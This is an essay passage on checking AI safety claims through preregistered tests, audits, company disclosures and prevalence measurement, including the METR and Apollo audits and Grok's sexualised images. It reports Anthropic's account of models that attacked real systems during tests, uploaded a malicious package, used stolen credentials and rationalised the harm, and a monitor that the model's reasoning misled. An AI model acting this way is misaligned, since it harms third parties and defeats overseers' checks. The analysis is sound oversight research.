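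The diary result is less impressive than it looks. Many of the false results were probably luck, since someone who flipped a coin for each of 100 diaries would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. About a quarter of all the diary results crossed the 53% line, so three-quarters of the false ones would have disappeared on the next model even if the models' results were unrelated, and 73% did. Repeating the test on the same model with new diaries might have worked almost as well. In the review task, false results reappeared about twice as often as coincidence would explain, which suggests that some set-ups produce false results in one model after another.

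The method also needs care if developers use it for safety tests, a use Thomas and colleagues did not study. Unlike an academic, a developer controls the next model and could train it to pass the test the company has just registered. The method would work better for outside testers, or for a developer that lets outsiders write new prompts once the model is finished.

### A sample entry

Here is what an entry might look like for a filter that blocks chatbot replies encouraging self-harm. The company and its numbers are invented.

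| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Filter 3.1, which scans each reply and blocks those that encourage self-harm |
| Model | Chatbot 8.2, build of 4 January 2027, with the same settings and other safeguards in both runs |
| Main outcome | The share of conversations in which the user sees at least one reply that encourages self-harm or explains how to do it |
| Test | 4,000 scripted conversations with people in distress, run once with the filter off and once with it on. Outside clinicians will write them after this entry is public |
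| Grading | Three clinicians grade each conversation without knowing which run it came from. The majority decides |
| Threshold | Success is a fall of at least 60%. If fewer than 40 conversations fail with the filter off, the test was too easy to judge the filter |
| Other outcome | The share of 4,000 harmless conversations in which the filter blocks a reply. This cannot replace the main outcome |
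| Technical errors | One repeat. If the error recurs, the conversation counts as a failure |
| Earlier tests | The company tried four versions of the filter on 600 other conversations and chose the one that blocked the most harmful replies |
| Dates | Registered on 11 January 2027. Testing from 18 to 29 January |
| Publication | Full counts by 26 February 2027, whatever they show. The company will date and explain any change to this plan |

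Suppose 80 conversations fail with the filter off and 36 with it on, a 55% reduction. Without the entry, the company could announce that its filter had more than halved harmful replies, and nobody would think to ask for more. The entry would show readers that the company had aimed for 60% and missed. The company could still argue, perhaps rightly, that 55% is worth having, but it couldn't pretend that 55% had been its target.

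The company also couldn't switch to a more flattering measure, such as the number of replies the filter blocked. If 26 February passed without any results, a journalist would know what to ask for. That may be the most valuable part of registration, because a company can drop an unregistered test that goes badly without outsiders noticing.

The minimum of 40 failures guards against a test like Anthropic's computer-use one, in which almost no attacks succeeded even without the filter.

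### Objections

One entry can cover a series of releases, which addresses an objection developers may raise, that their models change too fast for registration. The company could promise to run the same test on every version before release and to publish every result, which would take less work than writing a new plan each time. To avoid delaying an urgent fix, it could release the fix first and then register a test of whether it worked. Thomas and colleagues recommend writing the rule for which models qualify precisely enough that a stranger could apply it. Otherwise a company could decide that an awkward release was only a minor update and didn't count.

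Some tests have to stay secret. Publishing prompts about nerve agents could help someone make one, and a developer could train its model on any prompts it had seen. The tester can instead publish a hash of the test plan, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, provided the file contains enough unpredictable text to prevent guessing. If the tester later releases the plan or shows it to an auditor, anyone with the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan has not changed. Reuel and colleagues say that a report on an evaluation should mention hashes of unpublished plans.

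A hash doesn't show that there was only one plan. A company could publish hashes of ten plans with different thresholds and later reveal only the plan whose threshold its filter had met. The registry should therefore give each test a single number, and the entry should keep only the dangerous details secret and publicly name the safeguard, the kind of harm and the publication date.

A harder problem is that developers can run the test privately first and register it only if they like the result. If a company tries 20 useless filters, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will probably pass, and the company can then register a test of that one as if it were the first. Vaccaro proposes making people disclose their earlier tests, so that a company that lies risks exposure by any employee who knows the truth. New prompts written by outsiders after registration are a stronger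 protection, because the lucky filter again has only a 5% chance of passing.

Journal editors also helped medical registries, because they can refuse unregistered trials and researchers need to publish in journals. AI companies publish their own system cards, so no editor can reject them. A regulator could create the same pressure to register by giving no weight to unregistered results when it decides whether a safeguard is adequate, and a government department could do the same when choosing which chatbot to buy. The history of ClinicalTrials.gov suggests that they would also need to check whether results arrived on time, since more than a third of the results due by 2019 were missing despite a legal duty to report them.

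Finally, a registered test can still be badly designed. Marin dos Santos and Atallah found that the 2007 law had made more results public but that badly designed trials were still common. A developer could register a test with prompts so crude that any filter would catch them, pass it, and publish the result on schedule. Registration would at least let critics object before they knew the result. If a clinician points out on 12 January that real people in distress seldom write like the examples in the plan, the company can fix the test or explain why it won't. If the clinician waited until March, after the filter had passed, the company could more easily dismiss the complaint as a reaction to the result.

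## What audits and company disclosures let outsiders check

Registering a test stops a company from changing the question, but readers still have to trust the company's account of how the test went, because they can't read the conversations or interview the people who graded them. An auditor can do both, but must then convince people who will never see the same evidence.

In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX told the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could keep its pledge just by signing a contract with an auditor by December 31.

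### Who looks, who pays and who publishes

How far to trust an examination depends on what the examiner could see, who paid for it and who decided what to publish. These are the typical arrangements, though real ones often mix them:

| Type | What the examiner sees | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Anything the company chooses to look at | The company | The company |
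| Commissioned review | What the company agrees to share | Usually the company | The company, or both under a contract |
| Independent audit | Whatever the auditor needs to check the claim | Ideally, someone other than the company | The auditor, with narrow exceptions for secrets |
| Government testing | What the law or an agreement allows | Taxpayers | The government, which may owe the company confidentiality |

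METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has examined several leading developers under terms between those of a commissioned review and an independent audit. METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access to their models and credits for running them, but it took no payment for a six-day investigation at OpenAI in August 2026, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and internal tools but kept the power to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

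A company that chooses which audits to publish could withhold the unfavorable ones, as drug companies once did with clinical trials. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in 80% of the companies that have one and never reports a fault that isn't there. A clean result is then five times as likely from a sound company as from a faulty one. But if a company can secretly hire three such auditors and publish only the best result, a faulty company has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean result. A published clean result is then only about twice as likely from a sound company as from a faulty one.

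### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable AI systems. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum |
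| 2 | More private information and fewer company statements | Whether claims about risks across the company hold up too | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions still | More than at level 2, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | As little trust in the company as possible | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

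Suppose a company claims that its self-harm filter runs on every conversation. A level 1 auditor might test the chatbot and read the settings the company supplies. A level 2 auditor might also take records from the company's servers, interview engineers and look for products where the filter was off. Neither could be sure that the company hadn't prepared false records, which level 4 is meant to rule out.

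To keep audits independent, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't choose a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits, but the proposed rules would also restrict their employers.

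Many of these ideas come from financial auditing. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In one year, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. Congress then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

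Financial auditors can also issue a disclaimer of opinion, a standard way to report that they didn't see enough evidence to form an opinion. AI auditors need an equivalent even more, because companies often limit what auditors can see.

An accountant can compare the cash a company claims to have with its bank's records, using rules that apply to every company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies make few standardised claims that anyone could verify in this way, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She is right that an auditor can't yet certify that risk as low, but an auditor can already check narrower claims, such as that a filter was on or that a company reported the tests that went badly.

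### What auditors have published so far

In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through sabotage, but judged several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. These criticisms make METR's favourable findings more believable, because an auditor's approval is not evidence for a claim if the auditor approves every claim it sees.

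METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is a deeper examination of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. But METR had secured the right to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that they still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

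METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements, which an outsider with only the public report could not have done. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

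Auditors and companies still disagree over the terms of audits. Reuters found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought control over what auditors publish, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI said its cuts protected confidential information. In November, OpenAI announced assessments in which six evaluators from Apollo Research would spend four months inside the company. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training", as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If companies and auditors published a detailed scope before starting, readers could judge such disputes for themselves.

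### What a public summary must contain

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public may get a shorter version than the company's board. To count as evidence, that version has to be specific, as in these invented examples about a self-harm filter:

| Part | Too vague | Useful |
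|---|---|---|
| Scope | "We reviewed the company's safeguards." | "We checked whether filter 3.1 ran on English conversations in March 2027. We did not check other languages." |
| Access | "The company cooperated fully." | "We drew our own random sample of 5,000 conversations. The company chose the six engineers we interviewed." |
| Terms | "We are independent." | "The company paid a fixed fee in advance. It could remove trade secrets but not findings." |
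| What the company withheld, and why | "We omitted some confidential details." | "The company removed two of our seven main pieces of evidence to protect its training methods. Our second conclusion depends on one of them." |
| Findings | "The filter was broadly effective." | "The filter was off in 200 of the 5,000 conversations." |
| Earlier faults | "The company is acting on our advice." | "We reported five faults in September. Three passed our retest, one failed and one remains open." |
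| Expiry | None | "These findings lapse when the company replaces filter 3.1." |

METR already discloses some of the conditions under which it reviews a company's report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), begins by explaining that the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It adds that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. These few sentences let readers see that the review was light and weigh it accordingly.

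### Found, repaired and retested

An audit can give direct evidence of success if the auditor finds a fault, the company repairs it and the auditor tests again. This avoids the preparedness paradox because people saw the fault before the repair and can't argue that it never existed. If a safety filter was off in 200 of 5,000 sampled conversations before the repair and 3 of 5,000 afterwards, the repair almost certainly worked. The second sample should be new, because otherwise the company could pass by fixing only the cases the auditor had shown it.

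A well-known audit published in 2018 needed no private access. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guesses people's sex from photographs. Error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 21% to 35%. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the three products later that year, the rates had fallen to between 1.5% and 17%. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, were wrong for 31% and 22.5% of these women. This rough comparison suggests that the published results prompted the improvement. But the retest used the same photographs, so it may overstate how much the software improved on new faces.

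A retest shows that a company fixed a fault, not how many people the repair protected.

### Anthropic's account of its own failures

A company can also disclose faults that outsiders would probably never have found. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, revealed that the company's models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

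On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth incident and retracted part of its first explanation. In July it had thought the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic published the transcript, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation.

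Much of the assessment reflects badly on Anthropic. Its testing before release had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. One of its monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic hid that reasoning from it.

Anthropic also tested whether newer models had the same fault. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the fault remains. The models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the lower rate which change helped.

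A second experiment is more informative about the cause. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that started from the same partly trained model but received more training on respecting limits. The version with extra training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. An AI model assigned the scores, so an auditor should check a sample by hand.

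According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain that case. METR also helped, before its investigation began, because Anthropic found the records that led to the fourth incident while gathering transcripts to send to METR. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed those records. It then searched 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

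Press coverage mostly relayed Anthropic's own findings. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the first search had missed an incident, and Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, called Anthropic's document one of the year's more uncomfortable self-assessments by a major AI lab. METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, but does not appear to have published its findings yet.

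The late discovery also shows that an auditor can miss a problem because the company has missed it. The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed Opus 4.6 in March, it was partly reassured because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That was true of public use, but the January break-in had happened during testing, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

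Testing by an outsider would not necessarily have revealed the danger either. METR (2026) had examined Mythos 5 in June, using 38 difficult software tasks and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It was trying to measure how capable the model was, not whether it would attack a stranger's computer.

Companies that search hard for incidents can look worse than those that don't, and an auditor could correct for this by testing how well each company searches. Suppose one company discloses eight incidents and another discloses one. An auditor plants 20 realistic fake incidents in each company's records. The first company finds 16 of them, or 80%, which suggests it had about ten real incidents in total. The second finds two, or 10%, so its one disclosed incident also suggests a total of about ten. The two companies may be equally dangerous, but the public would have blamed only the first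 based on their disclosures.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose important risks to investors in their filings, and may face lawsuits if they mislead investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings warn of the ways AI harms people. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used AI models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. The models' labels closely matched the judgments of a person who checked samples of both.

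For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a company's filings from before and after:

| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Across all companies, filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk. Changes to Google's search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type before or afterwards. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

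The undisclosed share depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. It is 50% with 24 types, 42% with seven broad categories, and 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. The matching was generous in one respect, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. The incidents come largely from the news, so they reflect the biases of news coverage, and the study leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC. A company that didn't disclose a harm didn't necessarily break a rule, because companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important.

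A company can also disclose a risk without doing anything about it. The share of large American companies that named AI as an important risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but that increase doesn't measure changes in how dangerous their products are or how careful their managers are. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a precedent in cybersecurity, where companies' warnings had been associated with later breaches. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include warnings whatever their actual exposure.

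In a more encouraging precedent, injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those records covered what had already happened in the mines, while AI companies mostly describe what might go wrong.

### Secrets, fees and paperwork

Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, and an auditor can check whether they are using it as an excuse to withhold other information. METR (2025) reviewed the cuts to an earlier Anthropic report and found them justified on balance and accurately marked. As a rule, companies should be able to hide how a safeguard works but not how often it failed. If a result is itself a trade secret, a second auditor could examine the same evidence and publish a separate conclusion.

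Some findings would help attackers if auditors published them at once. An auditor who discovers a way to get weapon designs from a chatbot should wait to publish it until the company has had time to fix the fault. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI includes such a delay among its principles for outside assessors. The delay needs a fixed end date, or a company could suppress a finding by never finishing the fix. During the delay, the auditor could publish the number of unfixed faults and their severity.

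Auditors' dependence on their clients is harder to fix. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. The criticism of METR's authority is fair, but METR has repeatedly published disagreements with Anthropic, which a captive auditor would have been unlikely to do.

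Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them more honest. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the payment alone mattered. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could choose the auditors.

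Finally, an audit may check only a company's paperwork. Suppose a company requires staff to review every conversation flagged for self-harm within an hour. An auditor could confirm that the policy exists and that the log shows a review each time, even if the reviewers were closing cases unread. Logs can also be false. At OpenAI, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. A better auditor would pick 200 flagged conversations at random, read them, and report the number in which the user got help.

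## Measuring what a safeguard does after release

An auditor can find that a filter was on in 4,997 of 5,000 conversations and still not know whether it helped anyone. To find out, a company has to compare people who have the safeguard with similar people who don't. An AI company can do this more easily than a highway authority can, because it decides which version of its product each user receives.

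### Holding some users back

In a randomised holdback, the company switches a safeguard on for most users and leaves a randomly chosen group without it for a time. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average, and any news story or change to the app affects both. If the groups differ in harmful replies by more than chance would produce, the difference is therefore due to the safeguard.

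Suppose each group has one million conversations, with harmful replies in 15 per 10,000 without the safeguard and 5 per 10,000 with it. The company should expect about 1,500 harmful replies in the first group and 500 in the second. Chance moves each count by a few dozen, so the company could be confident that the true reduction was between about 63% and 70%.

If the harm is a thousand times rarer, at 15 and 5 per 10 million, the expected counts are 1.5 and 0.5. There is a 14% chance that neither group has a single case, and a 38% chance that the group with the safeguard has at least as many cases as the group without it. The safeguard is as effective as before, but the counts are too small to show it. The company would need about 15 million conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The largest chatbots have that many, but someone would have to find about 30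 harmful replies among 30 million conversations.

The company should randomise by user rather than by conversation. Otherwise someone whose request was blocked could open a new chat without the safeguard and get the harmful reply, which would make the safeguard look better than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments on how access to AI changes what people can do, but it warns of similar problems. People in the control group may use the AI anyway, effects may spread between colleagues, and the model may change during the study. It recommends fixing the model version and randomising whole groups where people influence one another. For a safeguard against fake nude images, the right group might be a school, since one pupil with the unprotected version could supply everyone else.

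### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, every group gets the safeguard, but on different dates. A company might add five of 20 countries each week, in random order, and use the countries still waiting as the comparison group. If harmful replies fall in each country only after the safeguard arrives there, a news story is unlikely to be the cause, because it would have had to reach the countries in the same random order.

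Randomising countries gives much less precise results than randomising users. People in one country share news, holidays and school terms, so a million conversations in Brazil are far from a million independent observations. The order in which countries get the safeguard also has to be random. If the company starts with the countries that had the worst month, regression to the mean will make the safeguard look more effective than it is, as happened with Britain's speed cameras.

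A staged rollout leaves no comparison group once the last country has the safeguard, so it can't show whether the effect lasts after users have had six months to find ways around it. Withholding the safeguard from a small group of users for six months can show this.

### Finding rare replies

Both designs require a count of harmful replies, but two million conversations are too many for people to read. The usual solution is to have people label a random sample and estimate the prevalence from it. In 10,000 conversations from each group, they should expect to find about 15 harmful replies without the safeguard and 5 with it. Even if the safeguard did nothing, 20 harmful replies would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time, so 20,000 labels would provide only modest evidence that it works.

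A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, could check every conversation, but its mistakes can hide a safeguard's effect when harm is rare. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If a million conversations included 1,500 harmful ones without the safeguard, it would flag 1,200 of those and 9,985 harmless ones. If the safeguard reduced the harmful conversations to 500 in a million, it would flag 400 of those and 9,995 harmless ones. Total flags would fall by only 7%, although harm had fallen by 67%. OpenAI describes this difficulty in its own figures and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

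The classifier is more useful for choosing which conversations people should review. In the group without the safeguard, reviewers could label 2,000 of the flagged conversations and find about 215 harmful ones, which scales up to 1,200 among all flagged conversations. They could also label 20,000 of the unflagged conversations and find about six, which scales up to 300. Together, the estimates give the correct total of 1,500. The second estimate is rough, because a count of six could mean anywhere from about 110 to 650 harmful conversations, but leaving it out would miss a fifth of the total.

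That sample matters most when the same classifier both blocks harmful replies and counts those that remain, because its count would be zero even though the 300 it missed reached users.

### The precedent on social media

YouTube and Facebook have published prevalence figures for years. YouTube's is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that the company estimates this rate, which excludes spam, by sampling views and having reviewers check the videos. Because it samples views instead of videos, each video counts in proportion to how often it was watched.

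YouTube's violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, is more informative than a count of removals. According to Arnold Barnett's report for the consultancy Analysis Group, YouTube removed nearly 9.6 million videos between January and March 2021. That number would rise if YouTube got better at finding bad videos or if people uploaded more of them. The violative view rate fell from 72 per 10,000 views in late 2017 to between 16 and 18 in late 2020.

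Google hired Barnett to check the method. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, called it "thoroughly sensible" after reading company documents, interviewing Google's data scientists and analysing summary data. This review gives some reassurance about the statistics, but little about whether YouTube's reviewers labelled videos correctly. An auditor could check the labels only by drawing a sample of views and relabelling the videos in it.

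A Verge article from April 2021, *Youtube violative view rate transparency stat*, raised a more basic objection, that the rate depends on what YouTube thinks it should remove. If YouTube stopped banning some kind of video, the rate would drop even if viewers kept watching the same things. An average also can't show who sees the bad videos. A rate of 17 per 10,000 views might mean that everyone sees one occasionally or that a small number of teenagers watch hundreds.

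Meta, which owns Facebook, estimates prevalence in a similar way, and in 2022 the accounting firm EY audited its figures for late 2021 and found them fairly stated. Facebook used to promote a different number, the share of the hate speech it removed that its software had found before any user complained. At the end of 2020 that share was about 97%. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents estimating that Facebook acted on only 3% to 5% of the hate speech on its site. Both numbers could be right, because the 97% leaves out the hate speech that Facebook never removed, which a prevalence estimate includes.

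### ChatGPT and people in distress

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement included something like a first prevalence report for a chatbot. The newsletter Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
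| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row. The figures are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's tools wrongly flagged five users in every 10,000 for psychosis or mania, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be mistakes. OpenAI said that the estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable with these. If they aren't comparable, a second report would be almost useless for showing a trend. The company can fix this by labeling one batch of conversations with both the old and new methods whenever it changes its method, and publishing both results.

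OpenAI's method for measuring replies also has a weakness. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used them both to train the model and to measure the 65% to 80% fall in bad replies that it announced. A model trained this way might learn to match the guides without improving as much at helping people. That could explain why clinicians found smaller falls, but so could their use of an older model for comparison.

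OpenAI could have used a holdback to separate the new model's effect from that of the hotlines and break reminders. It would have given everyone the hotlines and reminders but kept a small random group of users on the August model. Clinicians would then have graded the replies to both groups without knowing which model wrote them.

OpenAI has since made one roughly similar comparison. It introduced safety summaries to help ChatGPT notice risks that become clear only over time, and tested replies with and without them. It found that people had no meaningful preference between the two in everyday chats. This is a sensible check that a safeguard doesn't spoil ordinary use, but the test was internal and can't show how much the summaries help people in distress.

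### Counting Grok's images from outside

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that edits images on request and posts the results publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. Because the results were public, outsiders could count them without xAI's help.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated conservatively that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, labelled a random sample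 of 20,000 images and counted men and children as well as women. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is about 65% of the sample, which scales up to three million images.

The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which is appalling even at the low end. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That claim is stronger than the sample supports, because 23,000 is a midpoint rather than a minimum. The group also counted people in swimwear as sexualised, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse.

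Around 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that the account would stop undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Three outside groups measured what happened.

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that these made up 85% of Grok's images. Oh's later count comes from a weaker source, the unsigned news summary *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*. The nonprofit AI Forensics measured how many images showed people in "minimal attire", such as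 underwear or bikinis. Reuters reporters sent photographs of themselves to the Grok chatbot, not the public account, and asked for sexualised versions.

| Who measured | What they measured | Before the restrictions | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | Sexualised images an hour on X | 6,700 (85% of images) | 1,500 (60% of images), after the paywall |
| AI Forensics | Share of images on X showing minimal attire | 53%, 25 December to 1 January | Below 10%, 13–14 January |
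| Reuters | Requests that produced a sexualised image in the chatbot | Not tested | 45 of 55, 14–16 January; 29 of 43, 27–28 January |

Oh's figures imply that Grok went from making about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour to 2,500. Most of the fall in sexualised images therefore came from less use rather than from a change in how Grok responded to requests. The paywall also changed who used Grok. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users made 22% of the requests before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

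By 13 January the images had changed too. A fall from 53% to below 10% is far too large for chance, and AI Forensics reasonably took it as a sign that X had added some safeguards. But X didn't announce its ban on undressing people until 14 January, so it had either begun enforcing the ban earlier or done something else. Meanwhile, several governments had opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. A craze that grew fourteenfold in nine days might also have faded by itself, and nobody outside X can tell how much each of these factors contributed to the fall.

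The labels are accurate enough to detect a difference this large. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to label the 20,000 earlier images and checked 100 by hand, which leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Using another company's model also kept the system that made the images from judging them.

The public would have learned much less from X's own reports. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of its three reports assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Outsiders who try to collect the missing information can be blocked or sued. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, complains that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, another nonprofit. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over an earlier count of hate speech. A court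 dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the group counted Grok's images.

### Where the harm goes

X's restrictions applied to Grok's public account, but people could still use its app and website. Displacement occurs when a safeguard moves harm elsewhere instead of preventing it, and a company that counts only its own harmful outputs will mistake displaced harm for prevented harm. If 1,000 people want fake nude images and a safeguard stops 800 of them, the company will record an 80% fall. If 500 of the 800 then get their images from another service, the real fall is 30%. A holdback also misses displacement, because the company has no record of what people in the protected group do after they leave.

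The Reuters test suggests that anyone who moved from Grok's account to its chatbot would usually have obtained sexualized images. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the chatbot complied with 82% of requests in mid-January, often after being told that the person in the photograph was vulnerable. The rate was 67% in late January, but with so few requests, a drop that size could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so refusing them was clearly possible. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had still found such images on Grok's platform.

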